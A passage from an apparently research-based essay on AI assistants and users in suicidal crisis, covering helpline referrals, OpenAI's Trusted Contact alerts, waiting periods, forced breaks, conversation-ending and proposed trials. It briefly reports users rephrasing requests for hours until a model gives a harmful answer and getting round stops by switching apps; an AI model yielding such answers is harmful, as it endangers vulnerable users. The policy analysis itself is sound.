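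Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 and found a much higher rate, with 35% using AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. Pew's figure is the better guide to the country as a whole, because Ueda's respondents came from a commercial online panel and the survey counted ordinary personal difficulties as mental health concerns. Ueda's survey is more useful for what it shows about people who use AI this way.

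Most people who use AI for mental health support also have other people to talk to. About 80% of the AI users had seen a mental health professional at some point, compared with 70% of the whole sample. People with no close friends to confide in were no more likely than others to use AI this way. RAND reports that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots. When asked where they usually turn, nearly 60% of Ueda's respondents named family, 58% named friends, and 13% said no one.

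This suggests that *q* is fairly high on an ordinary bad evening, which is evidence against the assumption that assistants mainly reach people who would otherwise be alone. It is probably lower at 2 a.m., and lower still among people who think they are a burden. But it may not be close to zero even in a suicidal crisis. Most of the patients interviewed in Innsbruck had contact with another person between the first thought of suicide and the attempt, though not always to ask for help.

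Ueda also asked AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they had done so more or less often since they started using AI:

| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 511 | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 16% | 59% | 26% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 120 | 30% | 54% | 16% |
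| Heavy AI users | 83 | 51% | 37% | 12% |

Overall, twice as many people reported fewer visits as reported more. Current patients, in the second row, were almost bound to look better because anyone who stopped seeing a professional altogether is in the third row. The first row may overstate how much AI reduces visits, since people routinely finish therapy and would then truthfully report fewer visits even if AI had nothing to do with it. Ueda asked only AI users, so we can't tell how many other people would have said the same.

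The last row is the most worrying. People with suicidal thoughts had more than twice the odds of being heavy users, defined as those who talked to AI about their mental health every day, or for long enough on several days a week. AI may have replaced some of these people's appointments, or they may have turned to AI after losing a therapist. Only a study that followed people over time could distinguish between these explanations.

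Still, most respondents did not think AI was the better source of help. When Ueda asked some of them to imagine having suicidal thoughts, they rated human professionals about two points above AI on a seven-point scale. Many users already believe that a person would help them more, but are held back by the time of day, the effort or the fear of being judged. An assistant can build on this belief.

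### Loneliness and time with other people

An assistant might also change how much time people spend with each other over weeks or months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of talking to a chatbot and different kinds of conversation, and followed them for four weeks. By the end, participants across the groups were very slightly less lonely and spent very slightly less time with other people. Both changes were statistically significant, with a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each.

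If the chatbot caused both changes, they might be connected, since people who feel less lonely have less reason to go out and see anyone. But everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the results don't show what would have happened without one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the changes, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same criticism.

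People who spent longer with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier, see less of other people and depend on it more emotionally (coefficient of 0.10 for dependence). This result, which critics of AI companionship usually want to cite, is weaker than it looks, because participants were randomly assigned a kind of chatbot but largely chose how long to talk to it. People who were already lonely might well have talked for longer.

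Americans are more pessimistic than this evidence warrants. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% think they do more to help, and around three in ten aren't sure. Among adults under 30, 49% think they do more to hurt. These are opinions about other people's use. A month of daily use is also quite different from one night of acute distress, and nobody appears to have run a trial that measures whether using an assistant during acute distress makes a person more or less likely to contact somebody.

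### Telling a machine and hiding it from people

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew that she was anxious, sleeping badly and depressed, and had helped her find a therapist. But her mother, Laura Reiley, says that Sophie hid the depth of her distress from her family and her best friend, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. During this time, Sophie told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist, that she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and suggested the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted the line.

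No single thing explains a suicide, and one case can't show what a chatbot changed. But this case shows that someone can be open with a machine while hiding the worst from people who love her. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who hid her own suicidal thoughts at 25, disagrees in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025). She thinks it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy, because people have always confided in diaries and unsent letters. In one study she cites, 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden this from a therapist or doctor.

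Freedenthal is surely right that the secrecy predates AI assistants. But she acknowledges that a diary doesn't reply, and a reply may satisfy more of the need to be heard. Nobody has measured *r*, so we don't know whether getting a reply from an assistant makes people less likely to tell another person.

### Giving a number or making the connection

People who favour handover want the assistant to help users reach another person. The simplest way is to show a crisis line's number, which most models already do in most of the conversations that call for it. OpenAI also has a help page that explains what crisis counsellors do and suggests trying text or chat if the phone line is busy.

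Few people seem to contact a helpline when an AI suggests it. None of the 53 people in Ajmani's survey reported doing so, even when the AI had suggested it repeatedly. One respondent grew frustrated because the AI "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep without calling. Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier research in which helpline notices on search engines also did little to increase calls.

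Zero callers out of 53 doesn't mean that nobody calls. If 5% of people generally took up the offer of a helpline, a sample of 53 would contain no callers about one time in 15, even if the AI had made the offer to all of them. And 5% of the 1.2 million people OpenAI flags each week would be 60,000 callers, although some of the flags are false alarms. A helpline number takes one line of text and some people will use it, so an assistant should give it. But the assistant shouldn't treat giving the number a fifth time as more helpful than giving it the first time, unless the danger has increased.

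Ajmani and colleagues suggest replacing the bare referral with a "bridge conversation", in which the assistant and the user work out one person to contact and what to say. This is promising and fairly easy to test. A company could randomly give consenting users in distress either the usual referral or help with writing a message, then ask them the next day whether they had talked to anyone. By the formula used for the crisis card, a trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect a rise from 18% to 23% in the share who had. Randomisation would also remove the need to know *q*, because *q* should be about the same in both groups.

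Connecting the user directly to a person would go further than giving a phone number. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that she would like a trained human to "jump into the conversation" and offer help. The user would not have to find a phone, dial, wait and start again with a stranger. There appears to be no published evidence on how many people accept such a connection from an AI assistant, so the case for it rests on common sense and the poor record of giving people only a phone number.

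Common sense also suggests that a direct connection to a counsellor may not be enough for some users. It removes only one of the three main reasons Ajmani's respondents gave for choosing AI, the difficulty of reaching anyone. Users might still worry that the counsellor will judge them, or feel that they are wasting the counsellor's time. Someone who came to the assistant to avoid people could be startled when a counsellor joins. It would help to ask the user first, and to say that the counsellor is paid or has volunteered to be available.

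### Alerting someone the user has chosen

The third kind of handover brings in somebody the user already knows. OpenAI launched an optional feature of this sort, Trusted Contact, in May 2026, after earlier introducing alerts for the parents of teenagers. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe it, it works like this:

1. An adult user opens the settings and names one other adult, such as a friend or relative.
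2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. Automated systems look for conversations about suicide or self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. If they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly, and suggests ways to begin.
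5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI says the arrangement is not an emergency service. An alert that took the full hour would come too late for people who act within minutes of first thinking of suicide, and for many others it would come after the worst had passed. The contact would also have to be awake to read it.

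It could do more good over the following days. Severe states often return, and a friend who reads the message at seven can be there the next evening. The fourth step may be the most useful, because it happens during the conversation and gives the user a chance to speak first.

The feature would probably do nothing for Jo, who has fleeting thoughts of suicide and no plan. The reviewers would have to decide whether that is serious enough. The humiliated employee and the man eight months sober would trigger it only if they wrote about suicide or self-harm. The feature does not cover most acute distress, and in those cases the assistant can only encourage people to contact someone themselves.

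Users also have to know that the feature exists. In September 2026 a reporter at NPR, her editor and several other ChatGPT users said the app had never told them about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT set up an account and saw no mention of it. When she asked the voice version about it, the assistant at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone who is typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. This was an informal test with a handful of people, but OpenAI has published no enrolment figures that contradict it and has said only that adoption has been good.

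Suggesting during a crisis that someone add a contact is better than never suggesting it, but a crisis is a poor time to start, because the contact has to accept before anything can happen and may not see the invitation until morning. Whiteside tried the process and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups, who had experience of suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact in advance while they were thinking clearly. Wilcox would offer the option to every user before any emergency. OpenAI could do that by adding one screen to account sign-up.

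Even then, the people who enrol will tend to be those who already have someone they are willing to ask. Lockman doubts that a chatbot's nudge will persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Wilcox adds that a friend's refusal of the invitation could add to the user's distress, and that a user can switch to an account with no contact. In the formula's terms, Trusted Contact will probably reach more of the people who would have contacted someone anyway than of those who wouldn't. It could still help the first group at times when they would otherwise have stayed silent.

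### Whether people will still speak openly

The possibility of an alert may also stop people from confiding in the assistant. Whiteside told Psychiatric Times in 2025 that many people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves because they fear judgement, being treated differently or losing control of their choices. Before Trusted Contact existed, Freedenthal predicted that far fewer suicidal people would tell ChatGPT anything if it began notifying the police, hotline staff or other people. A reader quoted in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) credited ChatGPT with saving her life after her partner's suicide, partly because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police or alerting someone. Another reader of Freedenthal's site wrote that he would switch to a more private AI or run one on his own computer.

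These are a few people on one website, and they mostly object to something harsher than what OpenAI built. With Trusted Contact, users choose whether to enrol, pick the contact and get a warning before any alert, so they keep much of the control that Whiteside says people fear losing. The objection is far stronger against automatic reports to the police, which could frighten every user.

But users may not know the difference. After the launch, NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, asked what would happen if the machine was now "a mandatory reporter", although the feature is optional. Someone who half-remembers a story like that may tell ChatGPT less, even if they never enrolled. A person who enrolled while calm may regret it when she is distressed, and choose her words carefully so that her mother isn't alerted.

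OpenAI could easily miss this because, in its data, a user who has stopped confiding in the assistant would look much like one who feels better. A trial could distinguish the two by inviting a random half of new users to name a contact, then asking both halves some months later whether they had been in crisis and, if so, which people or assistants, if any, they had told.

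## What built-in pauses, time limits and ended conversations do

Governments, gambling companies and app designers all make people wait on purpose, and researchers have measured the effects of some of those waits. Evidence that a waiting period can help by delaying a dangerous act does not support making callers queue, because a queue delays help.

### Delaying the act

Some US states make handgun buyers wait, usually two to seven days, before they can collect the gun. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states that adopted such waits with other states between 1970 and 2014, and estimated that the waits cut firearm suicides by 7% to 11%. The estimate did not hold up when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some versions of the analysis also suggested that some people had turned to other means.

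Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, argue that earlier estimates were probably too high. The usual statistical method can compare states that adopted a waiting period with states that already had one. When they removed those comparisons, the fall in their own data shrank from 7% to 3.3%, though it was 6.1% among adults aged 21 to 34. They found no clear effect on older adults and no rise in suicides by other means.

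A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, described in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found about 5% fewer firearm suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall, which falls between these estimates. Firearms account for a little over half of US suicides, so a 5% fall in firearm suicides would cut the total by nearly 3% if nobody switched to other means. The smaller fall of 2% could mean that some people switched, or it could be noise. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* (2026) reports a much larger figure, 13%, but from a study whose design couldn't show that the laws caused the difference.

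These percentages are small partly because a waiting period can only affect people who set out to buy a gun. Its effect on someone who would otherwise have bought one in a crisis may be much larger. Donohue and colleagues point out that a wait of several days will outlast most episodes of severe suicidal thinking, which a ten-minute pause would not.

Physical barriers at public places where suicides are frequent have a far bigger effect at the place itself. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies to find out whether people went elsewhere instead. The table gives the results where restricting access was the only measure. A ratio of 1 means no change.

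| Suicides counted | Rate afterwards ÷ rate before (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| At the place itself | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.21) |
| At similar places nearby | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.38) |
| At places of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58) |
| By other methods | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.22) |
| All suicides | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) |

Suicides at these places fell by 91%, and there is no clear sign that they moved elsewhere, although the third row does not rule out a moderate shift. Too and colleagues cite an Australian study in which such places accounted for only 1% of all suicides. Preventing nearly all of that 1% would barely change the total, and the interval in the last row is far too wide to show such a small change.

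Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 reviews and reached a similar view. They found strong effects for barriers and small, less certain effects for firearm laws. They rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality, and the reviews of barriers repeatedly included the same few places.

Some measures apply to a person instead of a place, such as extreme risk protection orders, under which a court temporarily removes firearms from someone it considers dangerous to themselves or others. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (Brown, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared counties in four states that passed such laws with counties in eight that didn't. It estimated 675 fewer firearm suicides, with no measurable rise in suicides by other means. These orders depend on somebody noticing the danger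 and going to court, so they are also a reason to make sure other people know about it.

None of these measures delays contact with other people. A man who can't collect a gun until Thursday can still ring his brother on Monday night. The equivalent for an assistant is to refuse information that would make a suicide attempt easier, ask whether anything nearby would be safer out of reach, and keep talking to the person.

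The research on waiting periods also suggests that a delay works less well when people can easily avoid it. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. A lock on one chatbot should therefore have much less effect when another is a few taps away.

### Interrupting a habit

The app one sec adds a short wait before selected apps open. In a six-week field study of 280 people, cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), users opened those apps 57% less by the end. They backed out of 36% of their attempts, and over time they also made fewer attempts. But the participants had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study compared their later behaviour with their own first week.

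The app combines a wait, a message asking the user to reconsider, and a button for backing out. When researchers tested the three features separately in an online experiment with 500 people, the button had the strongest effect. The wait also helped, but the message did not. A prompt that only asks Jo whether she is sure she wants to continue may therefore do little.

*Before You Scroll Again* also cites a review in which lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. The paper notes that existing tools respond to how much people use their phones, not how they feel. A two-hour limit would therefore apply to Jo in the same way as to a student finishing an essay.

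The largest experiment on forced breaks comes from gambling. Norway's national operator already imposed a 90-second break on online players after an hour of continuous play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which some players were randomly given breaks of 5 or 15 minutes instead, for about a month in 2020. Players stayed away longer after longer breaks. Among the half of players who usually went back fastest, the 15-minute break increased the time before they played again by 1,863%.

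The longer delay was probably still short. The baseline figures appear to be in minutes, and if so, these players typically resumed about ten seconds after a break ended. Almost 20 times that is a little over three minutes. Players also bet as much as before once they returned, and most of the effect disappeared when everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had been through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still showed some of it.

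The experimental breaks included a logout button. More players used it as the breaks got longer, and those who did stayed away longest. They may have already wanted to stop, but the result fits the experiment with one sec, in which an easy way to leave helped more than the wait.

A forced break may also backfire. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes an earlier study in which Norwegian players spent more in the 24 hours after a 90-second break, but that study lacked a proper control group. Hopfgartner and colleagues mention a laboratory study of 141 students in which longer breaks increased craving.

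The timing of a break may matter as much as its length. One European operator imposed a 60-minute break on people who had deposited money at least ten times in 24 hours. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, the break raised the share of British players who stopped depositing that day from 27% to 68%. Ten deposits in a day is a sign of trouble, but an hour of play may not be. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be a user asking the tenth version of the same question.

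### Holding an angry message overnight

The humiliated employee wants her assistant to write her resignation, copy in the whole department and send it tonight. None of these trials involved angry messages, but they suggest how a hold might work:

1. The assistant replies at once, talks with her about the meeting and writes the draft if she wants it.
2. It tells her that it will hold the email until nine the next morning, and why.
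3. It shows two buttons next to the draft, one to delete it and one to send it now anyway.
4. At nine, it shows her the draft again and asks what she would like to do. It does not send the email automatically.

The delete button is included because the option to back out was the most effective part of the one sec app. The hold lasts all night because a grievance can outlast the agitation, and because a break of a few minutes changed little for the gamblers. The hold would start only when the request itself suggests trouble, such as an irreversible email written late at night in obvious anger, because users would soon abandon an assistant that held every email until morning.

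She needs the second button because she is an adult and may have good reasons to resign tonight. Her contract may set a deadline, or the meeting may have been the last of many. The assistant can't stop her anyway, since she could copy the draft into her own email program. The hold adds a decision and a little work before she can act.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers a sensible test for built-in pauses and limits. It counts friction as productive when it turns the user's effort towards the task or their own reasoning, and not when it only makes the tool harder or less pleasant to use. The researchers were trying to reduce careless reliance on AI answers, not design for people in distress, but the test applies to them too. Holding a user's email passes if the assistant uses the time to ask what she would want from her boss tomorrow,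 but would fail if she only saw a spinning wheel.

Jo's message is harder to delay because she wrote it herself and will send it from another app. The assistant can decline to polish it tonight and offer to read it with her in the morning. But this doesn't make her wait, and she may well send the message as it is. If she does, the assistant should still keep talking with her, since she will probably be more upset while she waits for his answer.

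### Waiting for help

Crisis line queues are unintended, but they are the best available record of what people in distress do when nobody answers immediately. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers the 19.1 million calls, texts and chats that 988 routed to its centres between July 2022 and September 2025.

| | Average wait for an answer, shortest and longest months | Share answered |
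| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | 31 to 39 seconds | 83% in July 2022, 90% in September 2025 |
| Texts | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 82% to 100%, depending on the month |
| Chats | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |

988 generally passes a call to a national backup centre after a two-minute wait, and a text or chat after five minutes. About one call in ten still ended without an answer in September 2025, or about 46,000 calls. Some states did much worse, and the lowest answered about 57% of calls. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* reports that callers in Nevada disconnected before an answer 11.3% of the time on average between January and November 2025.

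Some of these people left for reasons other than the wait. Officials told GAO that some change their minds about getting help at that moment and others lose the connection. But when texts and chats surged in June and July 2024, waits lengthened and a smaller share got an answer. This is consistent with waiting driving people away, although the surge could also have brought in more people who were unsure about making contact.

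Small design choices affect how long callers wait. When 988 tested a new version of its recorded phone menu, callers who got through did so nine seconds faster, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. That is about a quarter of the average wait.

No published study appears to have followed the people who hung up, so nobody knows how many tried again, called a friend, went to sleep or harmed themselves. Hansen and colleagues found no significant improvement in the population's mental health where states answered more of their own calls. But they measured the capacity of whole states, and callers whose own state didn't answer could still reach a counsellor elsewhere, so the result can't show how an unanswered call affects the caller.

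Some people give up while waiting for help, and we don't know how much harm follows. That uncertainty is a reason not to add waits to an assistant. A ten-minute pause before Jo's first reply would be more than 15 times the longest average wait for a 988 call, and nearly as long as texters waited in the worst month. People also queue for a counsellor because the counsellor is busy with somebody else, a reason that doesn't apply to an assistant.

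### What the companies' limits do

Anthropic gave two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case the models have interests of their own. Claude may end a chat if a user keeps making abusive or harmful requests and several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or if the user asks it to.

Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat where the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This exemption works only if Claude recognises the risk, which is harder when the user is abusive. The ability to end chats is meant for persistently abusive conversations, in which a user who is frightened and close to self-harm can look like one who is merely unpleasant.

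After Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message in the old one and continue from there. This limits the harm if Claude ends a conversation by mistake, but it also means the feature wouldn't do much to stop someone from repeating the same conversation.

The usage cap is a much harder limit, although nobody designed it with distress in mind. Hepburn ran into it while posing as someone in a suicidal crisis. A company that tells its model never to end a conversation with a user in danger should make sure the cap doesn't end it either. It could let any conversation with signs of danger continue past the cap, which would cost the company very little for most users. A few people might fake a crisis to get free messages, but that seems a small drawback.

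A chat that ends on request could be more useful. If Jo decided at three that she had read enough, she could ask the assistant to close the conversation, and she would have to start from the beginning to reopen the subject. She would set the limit herself, much as the patients in Zaboski's proposal agree their delays in advance. The assistant would first need to check that she wasn't in danger, and it could ask who she might talk to when she woke.

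Other companies mostly use reminders and rules for minors. In August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks to people in long ChatGPT sessions, and it later let parents set hours when a teenager can't use the app. In late 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, capped open-ended chat for under-18s at two hours a day and then removed it altogether. Neither company reported in its announcement how the limits affected users.

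The reminders are probably the weakest of these measures, judging by the apps and the gambling trials. Quiet hours resemble the lockouts that worked better than notifications, but they would also shut a teenager out at night, when the people around her are asleep and urges to self-harm may be strongest. A parent could reasonably want quiet hours with an exception for crises, so that the assistant would still answer a teenager who wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, but would not help her with anything else until morning.

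### What the law requires

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

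A reminder every three hours is better suited to long evenings with a chatbot than to a crisis, because it will reach very few people in acute distress. Few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours without a break, and on the shorter estimates, most people would no longer be in a severe state by the time the first reminder appeared. Jo would get no reminders because she is an adult.

The law will at least produce some data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users. The reports start on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. They will show how often chatbots referred people to crisis lines, but not whether anyone called. To find that out, California will have to collect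 more data, perhaps by having crisis lines record how callers heard of them.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It requires a notice every three hours telling users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, but the notice doesn't have to suggest a break. Neither state requires a chatbot to end a conversation about suicide.

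In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide that April at the age of 16, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to order several changes to ChatGPT, including adding parental controls and automatically ending conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

### For and against a hard stop

A hard stop ends the conversation whatever the user says next. Its great advantage is that it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Testers of Google's model showed that long conversations can go badly wrong, and a user who wants a harmful answer can spend hours rephrasing the request until the model gives one. A rule that closed the chat at the first request for a method would end most such attempts early. A court or regulator could also check it easily.

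If the assistant is no longer available, some people would probably turn to somebody else, particularly if the last thing on the screen was a way to reach a friend or a counsellor.

Stopping the conversation prevents harmful answers, but it also takes away the breathing exercise, the question about who is nearby and the half-written text to a friend. The evidence on barriers supports removing only the dangerous things. An assistant can do this by refusing every request for a method, however many times the user rephrases it, while continuing to talk about anything that might help.

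Supporters of a hard stop could reply that they want the rule because models have failed to keep refusing. That is a fair criticism of the models of 2025, and perhaps of some current ones. But a separate filter would address the same failure by blocking dangerous content without ending the conversation. The filter could also make mistakes, but wrongly blocking one reply does less harm than shutting someone out.

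A person can also easily get round a stop by opening a new chat, switching to another company's assistant or running a model with no safeguards on their own computer. People didn't seem to go elsewhere when physical barriers went up, but that would have taken a journey and a new plan, and some of the danger may have passed in the meantime, whereas changing apps takes seconds. A rule that pushed the most determined users towards the products with the weakest safeguards could do harm even if it was right to close every chat it closed.

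False alarms also matter. A rule triggered by any mention of methods would cut off a novelist, a nurse, a bereaved mother trying to understand how her son died, and a person with OCD who is terrified by thoughts they don't want to act on. Some of these people are in acute distress, and after being cut off once, they might not mention the subject next time.

The case for ending conversations automatically is weak unless a person takes over. If a counsellor has joined and the user is talking to them, the assistant can reasonably stop replying. If the user refuses the counsellor, or the counsellor takes 12 minutes to arrive, the assistant should keep replying. The case is slightly different for minors because a company can also bring in a parent, but the parent may be asleep, and the child still needs replies in the meantime.

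### A trial that could test friction

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned distressed users of an AI assistant to more or less friction. The closest experiment involved people very like Jo. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a break-up either to a survey alone or to the survey followed by one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink what the break-up meant. Chatbot users ended up less distressed, and a smaller advantage remained a month later among those who had completed the survey after the session.

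Menzel and Schimpf's trial shows that researchers can recruit heartbroken people, give them a conversation and follow up with them a month later. It didn't test delay, and the comparison group had no conversation at all, so some of the benefit may have come just from having something to talk to. Menzel and Schimpf want future trials to use a more active comparison.

A first trial of friction should delay only the requested action, because that is where the potential benefit is clearest and the danger smallest. Adults would sign up while calm, in the settings of an assistant that can send email or messages for them. The trial would begin for each person the first time they asked it, in evident anger or distress, to send something hard to take back. The assistant would then randomly do one of two things:

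- In the comparison group, it replies immediately, writes the draft, suggests sleeping on it and sends the message if the user still wants to.
- In the hold group, it does all of this but keeps the message until the next morning, with the delete and send-now buttons described above.

Both groups get the same conversation, so any difference between them must come from the hold. If one group's assistant instead sent everything without comment, researchers couldn't tell whether the wait or the suggestion to sleep on it had helped.

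The main outcome would be regret, measured a week later. Researchers should ask about regret in both directions, since somebody who let a resignation lapse might wish she had sent it. They should also ask:

- how distressed people felt an hour later and the next morning
- whether they talked to another person that night
- whether they sent the message another way, or asked a different assistant to send it
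- whether they harmed themselves, drank or did anything else they had been trying to avoid
- whether they kept using the assistant, and told it as much as before.

Asking whether people sent the message another way serves the same purpose as counting suicides at other places. If half of the hold group pasted the draft into their own email, the hold would look useless, though it may only have been too easy to get round. Asking whether people told the assistant less would detect a harm that the company's own data could miss.

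Suppose that 30% of people in the comparison group regret what they did, and that the hold cuts this to 20%. The trial would need about 290 people per group to detect the difference, according to the formula used for the crisis card. If the dropout rate were the same as in the French hotline trial, it would need to start with about 500 per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough people, but earning their trust would be difficult.

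The trial would need safeguards. The assistant would never delay a reply, and any sign of suicidal thoughts, violence, abuse or a medical emergency would end the hold and return the person to ordinary care. Ending the hold shouldn't automatically send the message, because a goodbye message is itself a warning sign. Trained staff would review those cases as they happened. An independent committee would monitor the results and could stop the trial. Participants could leave at any time with one tap, and under-18s couldn't join until the adult results were in.

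Even a trial of 1,000 people could not show that the hold doesn't increase self-harm. If 1% of the comparison group harmed themselves within a month and the hold raised that to 1.5%, researchers would need more than 7,700 people per group to detect the increase. The sensible course is to start with a small trial, exclude people in danger and enlarge it only if the committee sees no warning signs.

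Deferring reassurance needs a separate trial with different people. It should start with adults who have OCD, are already in treatment and have agreed the plan with their therapist. One group's assistant would answer every repeated question as usual. The other group's would answer a new worry once, then remind the person what they and their therapist had agreed and offer to stay with them while the fear lasted. The trial should measure OCD severity after three months rather than how people feel that night, because if the learning argument is right, the second group will feel worse at first. If they still feel worse after three months and their symptoms are no better, the argument for slowing down will have failed in the case its supporters consider strongest.
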